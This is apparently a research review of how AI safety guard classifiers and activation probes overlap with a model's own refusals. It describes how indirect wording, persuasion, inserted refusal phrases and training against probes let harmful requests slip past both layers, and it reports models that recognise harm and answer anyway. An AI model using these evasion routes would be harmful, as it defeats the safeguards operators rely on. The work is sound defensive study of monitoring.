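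The finding in the study's title, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, is weaker evidence of overlap than it sounds. Gemma refuses 89% of the direct requests, so most flags would fall on refused requests even if the failures were independent. The title also isn't quite true of gpt-oss-safeguard when requests are worded indirectly, because about half of its flags were on requests that Gemma answered. The case for overlap depends on the difference between the two recall figures.

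### Looser thresholds and stacks of guards

An operator could reduce these leaks by lowering the guard's threshold. Karne tried false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that every guard still caught refused requests more often than answered ones. That comparison may understate the benefit to an operator, who cares about the number of leaks. WildGuard's leaks among the 344 fell from 177 at a 1% false positive rate to 133 at 2%, 80 at 5% and 39 at 10%. Llama Guard 3's leaks fell much less, from 321 to 272.

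Few operators could accept blocking one harmless request in ten, and production limits are closer to the low end of the range. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is twice the share of queries that Anthropic's system flagged in its month-long trial, WildGuard let through 298 of the 344 and Qwen3Guard let through all of them. These are general-purpose guards, and a classifier that a company trains for a few narrow subjects may do better at this rate. But the result shows that guards' performance in the usual comparison, at 1%, depends heavily on allowing that many false positives.

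The choice of harmless prompts matters about as much. When Karne set the thresholds on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, the same 1% rate required stricter thresholds, and WildGuard's leaks went from 177 to 258. Those of gpt-oss-safeguard went from 162 to 270. (The 153 in the first table is a majority vote over three runs. This guard's scores bunch up so close to the maximum that 17 to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run.)

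Karne also combined guards, blocking a request if any of them flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, cut the leaks to 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone leaked only 116. With thresholds strict enough to keep the pair's false positive rate within 1%, the leaks rose to 163, no better than the best single guard. Averaging the two guards' rankings of the requests reduced the leaks to 133, but averaging beat the best single guard for only one of the 21 possible pairs. All seven guards together leaked 184 at a 1% false positive rate.

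Shared failures seem to explain little of this result. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two guards missed the same requests more often than independence predicts, but the excess was small. The best pair let through 163 requests, where independence predicts 149. gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard together let through 190, close to the predicted 192, and were still worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The main obstacle seems to be the shared false positive limit, because adding a second guard forces the operator to make both flag fewer requests. The 344 requests are also a selected group that Gemma answers only in softer wording, so comparing guards within it removes some of the variation in difficulty that makes them fail together.

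### How far the result carries

Among requests worded the same way, Gemma might answer the less serious ones, and the guards might reasonably flag the more serious ones. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four text guards, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by factors from 1.13 to 1.88. For individual guards, this pattern did not hold in 4 of the 32 combinations of guard and category, mostly in the smallest categories. Severity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although requests also differ in severity within a category.

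The study counts a request as answered if the model complies at least once in eight tries, which is a demanding standard for the model. A request that Gemma answers one time in twelve has an even chance of being counted, and it then counts the same as one that Gemma answers every time. The study therefore overstates leaks for a user who asks once and gives up, but it is much more realistic for a user who tries again, which takes almost no effort. Errors in judging make the study understate leaks, because human annotators often found compliance in responses that the judge model had labeled harmless deflections.

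A more serious limitation is that the text guards are never given Gemma's answers. An exchange classifier should help most when an indirect request seems innocent but the answer is plainly harmful. The study's automated graders classified most of the answers as harmful, but they were also given the original request, whereas a guard in a live system would have only the softened version.

Another experiment suggests that answers do help. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a system in which small models draft answers to a prompt and an existing guard reads the drafts along with the prompt before the main model runs. The paper reports that this cut the rate of missed jailbreak prompts by 32.4% on average compared with guards that read only the prompt, while accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. However, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports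 that some guards treat the typical wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is safe, even when the rest of the answer is harmful.

Karne repeated the measurement with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which is more willing to answer than Gemma. It complied with 482 requests in indirect wording, 114 in direct wording and 27 in blunt wording. It refused 470 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and the guards let through between 195 (gpt-oss-safeguard) and 422 (Llama Guard 3) of these. All four text guards again had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones, though in indirect wording the ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard rounded to 1.0. The guards' verdicts are the same as before, because a text guard's score doesn't depend on which model it protects. The replication therefore shows that the result isn't specific to Gemma, but it adds no new requests or guards.

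Both models are open, all the requests are single messages in English, and none of the guards is one that a large developer runs on its own products. It is unclear how often people phrase harmful requests indirectly in practice. The overlap may not be permanent, since retraining Qwen3Guard on all three wordings raised its recall on held-out answered requests from 24% to as much as 98%, though it also produced more false positives.

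### Other tests of what a guard adds

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, so researchers can count its blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Most papers report only the total. In one test on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only three without a guard. WildGuard blocked all 100. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, and the number of harmful answers fell from three to two, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

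Another model, Pixtral-12B, left many more harmful answers for a guard to prevent. It gave harmful answers to 60% of the same requests when they arrived as images instead of text. A guard that can read images reduced this to 2%. Two guards that read only text left it at 59% and 61%, because they never received the requests. An operator could not have predicted this from a block rate of 81% or 100% on text requests.

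Zhang and colleagues also tested WildGuard on text requests that earlier methods had disguised, without tuning the disguises to the guard. They used two kinds of disguise on two models, for 400 cases in all. The guard blocked 116 of these, or 29%. Harmful answers fell from 207 without the guard to 148 with it, a reduction of 28.5%. The guard therefore removed harmful answers at almost the same rate as it blocked requests overall, as would be expected if its blocks were independent of the models' refusals. This is a rough check, because random variation in the models' responses affects both totals, and the rates differ between the four pairings of disguise and model. It is still a reason not to assume that Karne's overlap holds for every set of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a guard contributed a great deal, reducing the success rate of optimised attacks from 74% to 3%.

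Retrieved documents, like wording, can probably affect both layers in everyday use. Many systems look up documents and add them to the user's request before the model answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests and gave the combined text to five guards. On average the verdict changed for 10.9% of requests, and in 72% of those cases a correct verdict became a wrong one. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 3% to 24% across guards. Guards that also read the answer changed 8.4% of their verdicts. Earlier work that She and colleagues cite found that added documents often make the models themselves less safe. If the same documents weaken both the refusals and the guard on the same request, they would increase co-failure, but neither team tested a model and a guard together.

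Two further studies report what a "guardrail" does for an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, but they are less relevant than they first appear. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) do use the right denominator, the tasks the model failed without a guardrail. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 through 580 office tasks, of which it failed 151, then repeated the tasks with a guardrail in place. The guardrail recovered 30 of the 151 failures (about 20%) and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks that had succeeded.

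But these failures were mistakes in carrying out tasks, not harmful requests that the model had answered. In nearly half, the agent skipped a necessary step, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. The others were mostly repeated steps, wrong tools and missing details. Unlike a guard that blocks text, the guardrail checks each action before the agent takes it, explains what is wrong, and lets the agent try again. The 20% figure measures how well one model can correct another's mistakes during a task, so it can't be used to estimate recall on answered requests.

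In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone or computer screen for a user. Their guardrail is an instruction in the agent's system prompt to refuse risky operations. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to being reminded of the rules, not the effect of an external layer.

The results still allow a comparison between explicit and concealed requests. Each of three models received 86 requests that stated a harmful aim openly and 86 that concealed it. With the instruction, concealed requests succeeded more often on all three models, by 9.3 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Plus and by 3.5 points, or three requests out of 86, for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the instruction, concealed requests had no consistent advantage and did slightly worse than open ones on Claude and GPT. Gemma, by contrast, answered 28 times as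 many requests in indirect wording as in blunt wording. Perhaps requests tied to a screen work differently, or the open requests in this experiment were less blunt. Either way, the strong effect of wording on Gemma's refusals may not extend to every model and task.

### Models that recognise harm and answer anyway

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. A guard is more likely to catch the request in the second case, since the request contains enough information for at least one system to identify it as harmful.

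Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, looked for the second kind of failure by sending a prompt to a model as an ordinary request and separately asking the same model whether the prompt was harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A guard built from the same model could therefore have stopped many of these answers, so two layers with the same training data and weights don't necessarily fail on the same prompts.

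How much such a guard would add in practice depends on its false positives. Mistral Large flagged 10.6% of the harmless prompts in this test as harmful, ten times the rate that Karne allowed, and a model that flags so many prompts will also flag many of the requests it answers. GPT-4 had a detection rate of 86.8% at a false positive rate of 1.5%. It and the other general models scored better overall than the five specialised products in Mariaccia and colleagues' comparison. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

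Later work separates recognition from refusal in other ways. *Self-Guard* (2026) describes reasoning models that can write words such as "harmful" or "illegal" in their reasoning and then comply. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, calls this outcome "informed compliance". It also counts "blind refusals", in which the model declines without any sign that it understood the danger. A blind refusal passes an ordinary refusal test, but the model might not refuse a slightly different request.

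*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorts harmful answers by whether they openly acknowledge the harm, but does not use this to judge whether the model recognised it. A model could recognise harm without mentioning it, or add a stock warning without recognising any. In Karne's tests, Gemma's activations contained a weaker signal of harm for the requests it answered than for those it refused, so at least some of its failures to refuse seem to begin with poorer recognition of harm.

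## Why the layers overlap, seen from inside the models

A refusal-trained model and an external classifier can fail on the same request because the same feature of the request misleads both. Researchers can't identify that feature from outputs alone, so they look for it in the activations. They can measure how strongly each system represents a request as harmful, and change the activations to see whether the output changes.

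### Harm and refusal directions

The activations for a single token can be a list of thousands of numbers. To find out whether they contain information about harm, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $v$, is a harm direction. The harm reading of a new request $x$ is how far its activations $h(x)$ lie along that direction compared with ordinary harmless messages:

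$$r(x) = \frac{v \cdot h(x) - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation (SD) of $v \cdot h$ over the harmless messages, so a reading of +2 is two SDs above the average harmless message. A refusal direction comes from the same subtraction, using requests the model refuses and requests it accepts.

The $v$ from this calculation may represent more than harm. If the harmful examples are also blunter than the harmless ones, $v$ will include bluntness too. Researchers therefore test a direction by adding it to the activations while the model processes a request, which is called steering, and observing what changes.

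Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the refusal direction well known in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that removing one direction from a model's weights was enough to make the model answer harmful requests while remaining about as useful. Karne cites two 2025 papers that complicate this finding. Pan and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues each found refusal spread over several directions that need not be independent.

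In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction also represents harm, as many researchers had assumed. They recorded activations in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, after the markers that chat software adds before the model answers. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but after the markers they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

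Zhao and colleagues therefore took the harm direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the markers. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them when steered along the harm direction and up to 100% when steered along the refusal direction, but the harm direction was much less effective on the other two models.

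To tell the two effects apart, they followed each request by asking the model whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer was therefore "No", which sounds like a refusal. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the model classifies a request and the refusal direction mainly affects its tendency to decline. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B, strongest in the late stages of the model's computation, and the same structure in five model families.

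### When refusal fails and the harm reading stays high

If a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, a monitor that uses the harm reading could catch requests that refusal training misses. Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases among three kinds of successful jailbreaks. Two kinds generally lowered the refusal reading, but the harm reading stayed high for some prompts. The third kind, persuasion, rephrases a request to make it sound acceptable. Some persuasive prompts lowered the harm reading too, so far that the request looked harmless by that measure.

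Latent Guard, the activation monitor in Karne's comparison, comes from this work. On plain harmful requests that the models accepted, it flagged 94% for Llama 2, 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, flagged 46%, 37% and 59% of the same requests. The difference was larger on average for successful persuasive prompts, where Latent Guard flagged 42%, 65% and 75% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 0%, 7% and 18%. In many cases, then, the activations still contained a usable signal when persuasion succeeded.

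An operator can't infer from these percentages how well Latent Guard would work at a strict false positive rate, because Zhao and colleagues didn't choose a threshold from ordinary traffic. They flagged a request whenever its activations were closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, this rule flagged none for Llama 2 but 21.5% for Llama 3.

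The separation may also help when somebody weakens a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm reading barely changed. A company that hosts customers' fine-tuned models could therefore lose much of the trained-in layer and still have a working monitor, at least after narrow training of this kind.

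### Softer wording lowers the harm reading in both systems

Natural rewording has a different effect from most of these jailbreaks. Karne took harm readings in Gemma and two guards for the 647 requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording. The table gives the average readings for Gemma and Qwen3Guard, grouped by whether Gemma answered or refused. Each system has its own scale, so values can't be compared between systems.

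| Wording | Gemma: answered | Gemma: refused | Qwen3Guard: answered | Qwen3Guard: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +1.2 | +3.1 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| Direct | +1.5 | +3.9 | +3.4 | +4.0 |
| Blunt | +1.5 | +4.9 | +3.7 | +4.4 |

A threshold on the reading alone that flags 1% of harmless messages would be +2.1 for Gemma and +3.5 for Qwen3Guard. In Gemma, the average answered request is below that threshold in every wording, which explains why Latent Guard did badly on answered requests in Karne's tests. Even a lower threshold that flags 10% of harmless messages misses half of the answered indirect requests, compared with 14% of the refused ones.

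The group averages compare different requests, because Gemma answers many more of them when the wording is indirect. Following the same requests from one wording to another is more informative. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one, the harm reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard, while Gemma's refusal reading fell by 5.7. A monitor built on the harm reading therefore loses its signal on the same requests that Gemma starts to answer.

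This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because a model can encode harm and refusal separately and still have both readings fall when a request becomes less explicit. Persuasive prompts, the exception in the jailbreak experiments, are also the most similar to Karne's indirect requests. How much a harm monitor adds therefore depends on why the model failed to refuse. It has a good chance of catching the request if something suppressed the refusal without affecting the harm reading, but a poor chance if the wording made the harm hard to recognise.

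Text guards have a similar dependence, although they don't use Gemma's activations. In Llama Guard 3, the average reading for answered requests rises from +0.8 in indirect wording to +2.5 in blunt wording, and applying a 1% threshold to this reading nearly reproduces the guard's verdicts. The reading explains less in Qwen3Guard, where it would flag 13% of the answered indirect requests while the guard flags 26%, so the guard must also use other information.

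### Changing a guard's verdict without changing the text

The readings show that explicitness and harm are correlated, but not that explicitness affects the verdict. Karne tested whether it does by steering Qwen3Guard. Using half of the requests, Karne computed the average change in the guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added this change to its activations for the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma answers. This made the activations more like those for a blunt request without changing the text.

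The guard flagged 26% of these requests without steering, and 100% when the steering was as large as the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. Three controls help interpret this result.

| Size of push (1 = average change from indirect to blunt) | Explicitness direction | With the harm direction removed | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
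| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Pushing in a random direction rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would make the guard flag more. The push also doesn't seem to work only by raising the harm reading. Removing the harm direction leaves about half of the effect at pushes of 0.2 and 0.5, and most of it at 1, even though the harm reading hardly moves.

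The most informative control used harmless requests. Karne had 450 ordinary WildChat prompts rewritten in the same three wordings and computed an explicitness direction from those rewrites alone. A full push along this direction raised the flag rate to 96%. The direction can't have picked up harmful content from the rewrites, because they contained none.

But all the steered requests were harmful, so the test doesn't show that blunt wording alone would make the guard flag a harmless request. A request's content and wording probably both affect the verdict, and indirect wording leaves many harmful requests just below the guard's threshold.

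The experiment has other limits. Karne steered one guard in one way, at eight stages of its computation at once. Safety behaviour can involve several directions, so removing one doesn't remove all information about harm. Artificial pushes can also produce activations that no real text would cause. Random pushes up to size 1 had almost no effect, but a random push of size 2 damaged the guard enough to cut its flag rate to 7%.

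Karne didn't steer Gemma, so the evidence that explicitness causes a verdict to change comes from inside the guard but only from the behaviour of the protected model. That is still enough to explain some co-failure, because if both systems treat explicitness as evidence of harm, softer wording makes a harmful request harder for both to recognise.

### Common data, labels, base models and policies

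Explicitness could affect both layers because they learn from similar examples, use labels written by similar models, start from the same base model (the general model that developers fine-tune), or follow the same policy. All of these explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence about wording.

Karne's results allow a rough check on whether shared training data makes guards fail together. WildGuard, the two probes and Latent Guard all use examples from one dataset, WildGuardMix. When an operator combines two of these four and holds the pair to 1% false positives, the pair misses 6 to 10% more of the 344 requests than independence predicts. The other fifteen pairs miss about 3% more on average. This difference fits the shared-data explanation, but there are others. WildGuard's excess is about as large with gpt-oss-safeguard (9%) and larger with Qwen3Guard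 (13%), and neither is known to use WildGuardMix. The probes and Latent Guard also read the same activations. Finally, these figures compare guards only with one another, whereas an operator needs to know how a guard's data overlaps with the refusal training.

Model-written labels could make both layers fail on the same requests. If a language model labels the training examples and doesn't recognise an indirect request as harmful, the guard learns to let such requests through. A model refusal-trained on similar labels would learn to answer them. In Karne's study, automated graders judged answers harmful less often than human annotators did. This shows that automated labels can consistently miss harm, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect on a guard.

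Using a model to write training data can also leave gaps that matter less. Karne's rewriting model refused some requests about biology, so a guard trained on its output would have few such examples and might miss those requests. If the protected model refuses the same requests, the guard's misses won't cause leaks.

On indirect requests, Qwen3Guard appears to overlap less with Qwen3-32B, which comes from the same family, than with Gemma. Karne's published ratios imply a correlation φ of about 0.13 for the first pair and 0.29 for the second. If a common base model made layers fail together, the first correlation should be higher. Llama Guard 3, which comes from another family, has a φ of about 0.27 with Qwen3-32B. One guard and two models are too few to settle whether a common family increases overlap, especially as Qwen3-32B answers many more requests than Gemma. But overlap clearly doesn't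 require a common family, and a common family didn't produce a large overlap here.

The closest evidence on whether a common policy explains the overlap comes from gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes its policy as text. Karne ran it with two policies, one modelled on Llama Guard's categories and the other on WildGuard's. It missed 153 of the 344 requests with the first and 172 with the second, and with both it caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Changing the policy therefore didn't remove the overlap. But both policies cover the usual kinds of harm, so this doesn't test the more worrying case of a policy that omits one.

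### How a refusal can mislead a guard

The training data for guards that read answers shows one connection between the layers. Developers need examples of harmless responses to harmful requests, and a refusal-trained model is a convenient source. They often get the harmful responses from models without refusal training. Refusal language then appears almost exclusively in examples labelled harmless.

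*When Refusal Looks Safe* found that WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and that all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can do well on such data by treating a refusal phrase as proof of safety. It cannot learn from WildGuardMix how to handle an answer that sounds like a refusal but then supplies the harmful content.

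The study tested whether guards rely on this shortcut by inserting a short refusal phrase into answers that people had labelled harmful. It tried three refusal phrases and, as a control, three sentences that weren't refusals. On one test set of 282 harmful answers, at least one refusal phrase made WildGuard change a correct "harmful" verdict for 38% of the answers, compared with 0.7% for the control sentences. For the two GuardReasoner models, the figures were 22% and 16%, with controls of 5% and 6%. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is undisclosed, changed their verdicts for about 6%.

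Two guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0 did much better, at 5 to 6%, close to their control rates. That dataset includes 5,200 added harmless responses in more varied styles, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help. This supports the training-data explanation, although the guards also differ in other ways.

The shortcut could let harmful answers through when refusal training works only partly and the model apologizes before giving a harmful answer. The apology, which comes from refusal training, would then make the guard less likely to catch that answer. Researchers inserted the phrases in this experiment, so the 38% doesn't estimate how often this happens in use, which depends on how often the protected model writes such mixed answers. Guards that read only the request can't have this problem.

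Developers may be able to remove the shortcut without retraining the guard. *When Refusal Looks Safe* describes a way to find and switch off the small set of internal components most closely associated with the shortcut. Switching them off lowered the average share of changed verdicts across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% on the same test set, with little change in how well the guards recognised harmful answers and genuine refusals.

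### Probes after a model update

An activation probe also depends on the first layer because updating the model changes the activations the probe reads. The same update can change which requests the model refuses, so both layers could get worse at once. A text guard would still classify the same text as it did before.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the updated versions. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, but in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning.

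Across all updates, 36% of the cases with harmfulness probes showed a drop this large. The median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning barely changed the harm reading, but they used different fine-tuning and read the activations differently. Both studies found that the information about harm usually survives. Duan recovered most of the lost performance by fitting a new probe to the updated model. In a separate set of repair tests, aligning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, without any new labels.

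A probe can also become unreliable while its AUC stays almost the same. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, harmful requests still score above harmless ones, but more harmless requests cross a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. It fell to half or less in only one. AUC changed by at most 0.006 in any of the 18.

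Most of these failures would block too many harmless requests instead of letting more harmful ones through. An operator would probably hear about that from users, whereas nobody complains when a guard starts to miss harmful requests. Overblocking also takes little work to fix. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 1%.

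In an earlier paper, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a more alarming result. A small disturbance of the activations lowered a toxicity classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, while its average confidence stayed high. But they added artificial disturbances instead of updating a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The disturbance may also be larger than the rotation of about 1 degree they describe, because their formula for random noise gives about 30 degrees when applied to a list of 896 numbers. Duan's results and Shire and Kim's are a better guide to real updates.

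None of this shows how often a probe and a model's refusals fail together after an update. Shire and Kim cite one relevant study of compressed models, in which a probe's intact AUC did not guarantee that the model still refused. Under one kind of compression, the probe also flagged fewer requests at its fixed threshold. A developer should therefore check refusals and the probe on the same prompts after each update.

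Developers can cause a similar failure by using a probe as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower a probe's harm score. When the probe stayed fixed, training shifted the activations across its boundary between harmful and harmless, which let the model evade it. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, a newly fitted probe could still detect harm in the activations. If a developer uses a probe to train refusals and then installs the same copy as a guard, the model may already have learned to evade it.

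### Retraining a guard on different wordings

If guards miss indirect requests because they treat explicitness as evidence of harm, training them on the same request in different wordings should help. Karne tried this with Qwen3Guard, training it on 450 of the 647 requests and testing it on the other 197. Gemma answers 105 of the test requests in indirect wording, and 88 are requests that it refuses in blunt wording but answers in a softer one.

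The versions of the guard differ in their training data, and each had its threshold reset to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Any remaining increase in false positives therefore appears on particular kinds of harmless text. One test used harmless requests worded indirectly. Another used XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with words that often signal harm, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The last column gives average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts, most of them disguised or reworded. All figures are averages over three training runs.

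| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Leaks among the 88 | False positives: indirect wording | False positives: XSTest | Recall on 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 69 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 50 | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 0 | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 5 | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
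| As above, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty | 88% | 7 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording, alongside ordinary harmless prompts, raised recall on answered requests from 24% to 42%. Replacing the originals with all three wordings raised it to 98%, so most of the improvement came from the variety of wording. Even with its threshold loosened until it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, the original guard reached only 68% recall.

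But this version also flagged 16.1% of indirectly worded harmless requests. All its indirect training examples had been harmful, so it had learned to associate indirectness with harm. Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 harmless requests, each in the same three wordings. False positives on indirect text fell to 1.1%, while recall on answered requests stayed at 89%. The gain on the other test sets shrank from 20 percentage points to 11.

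False positives on XSTest remained high, at 9.4%. Words associated with harm had appeared mainly in the harmful training examples, so the guard became more likely to flag requests containing them. The extra wordings hadn't caused this, since training on the original requests alone gave a rate of 13.7%.

To reduce false positives, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from OR-Bench, to the training data with harmful and harmless rewordings. False positives on XSTest fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%. Recall on Karne's own answered requests stayed high, at 91%, but average recall on the other 24 sets fell from 55% to 44%, the same as the original guard's. Recall on persuasive prompts fell from 36% to 4%.

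The reason seems to be the style of the OR-Bench prompts, which are typically indirect requests on subjects close to harm, all labeled "safe". Persuasive prompts and many jailbreaks are written in much the same way. The guard learned to treat this style as a sign of safety, even in harmful requests. Karne's harmful rewordings protected it on the kinds of requests it had trained on, but not on unfamiliar ones. The damage was worse without the rewordings. When Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the version trained on original wordings, recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%, and about 87 of the 88 requests leaked.

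Training a guard on prompts from OR-Bench or similar sets can reduce false positives, but it can also cause the guard to miss the harmful requests that the model is most likely to answer.

To make the last version in the table handle harm words more carefully, Karne added 450 harmless requests that contain them, again in three wordings, and a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless text. This halved the false positives on XSTest to 4.8% and left recall on answered requests almost unchanged. Recall on persuasive prompts fell from 36% to 23%, still well above the original guard's 8%. An operator has to decide whether false positives or missed persuasive prompts matter more for its users.

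Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern with larger drawbacks. Recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 99% with harmful rewordings, but was 90% when harmless rewordings were also included. That version flagged 30% of XSTest, and the additional harm-word examples and penalty reduced this to 13%.

The recall of 89% or more on answered requests probably overstates what an operator would gain in use, because the same model rewrote the training and test requests, so the new test requests were similar in style to the training ones. The gain of 11 percentage points on the other sets is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar prompts, although Karne didn't check which of those prompts Gemma answers. The improvement is still evidence that the overlap comes partly from how developers train guards, and that they can reduce it without changing the protected model.

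## Experiments with an attacker who adapts

The requests in Karne's tests stay the same whatever the model and the guards do. Somebody who wants a harmful answer can instead notice what gets blocked and try something else. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, measured how often safeguards fail together against an attacker of this kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed then corrected a fault in the design, repeated the experiment and came to a more cautious conclusion in the revised paper, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

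The experiments used 100 harmful behaviours (things a model shouldn't help with) from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The protected model was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with weak refusal training. For each behaviour, an automated attacker searched for a prompt that would get a harmful answer. If a safeguard was in place, the attacker adjusted its prompts to get past it. The attacker ran each search three times, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. An attempt succeeded only if the safeguard let it through and Vicuna gave an answer that an automated grader judged harmful.

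There were seven safeguards. Two filters look for statistically unusual text, one using the likelihood of the words and the other using odd tokens. Two probes read Vicuna's activations, one early in its computation and one midway. A guard classifier with 8 billion parameters checks prompts and answers. The remaining two safeguards change what Vicuna generates. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal. The other runs Vicuna on several altered copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the answers refuse or comply, and returns an answer from the majority.

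Vicuna's refusal training is present in every test, so it isn't one of the seven. Most of the paper therefore compares external safeguards with one another. However, for one set of prompts, the published counts are enough to determine whether the guard fails on the same prompts as the refusal training.

### Three ways to count shared failures

Suppose the forbidden behaviour is explaining how to fold a paper crane. An attacker gets the instructions past a text filter with one prompt and past the guard with a completely different one. Both safeguards have failed on the same behaviour, though perhaps neither prompt would get past both. This is behaviour-level overlap, and it shows whether safeguards are vulnerable on the same subjects.

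Prompt-level overlap requires a single prompt to defeat both the filter and the guard. If the attacker sends one prompt about cranes to a system with the filter and to another with the guard, the prompt counts only if both systems give the instructions. The leak-rate formula uses prompt-level overlap because every layer of a real system has to handle the same prompt.

The assembled leak rate is the share of behaviours for which the attacker gets a harmful answer from the whole stack. The crane prompt that succeeds against the whole stack may be one that no search against a single safeguard found. Combined safeguards can also affect one another. For example, an added instruction changes Vicuna's activations, which are the input to a probe.

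### Two runs of one attack already agree

The first version of the paper found a positive correlation for all fifteen pairs of safeguards it could measure, with φ from 0.30 to 0.75. These values are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they appear, for two reasons. First, the searches used the same random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could face exactly the same search and automatically get matching results. Second, some behaviours are easier to get from Vicuna than others, which makes any two sets of results look alike even when the searches use different random numbers.

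To find out how alike the results of repeated attacks are, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model alone three times, with different random numbers each time. The average φ between two runs was 0.620. Each run succeeded on about 74 of the 100 behaviours, so two runs with unrelated successes would both succeed on about 55. A φ of 0.620 means they both succeeded on about 67. No safeguard was present, so this agreement can't come from anything that safeguards share.

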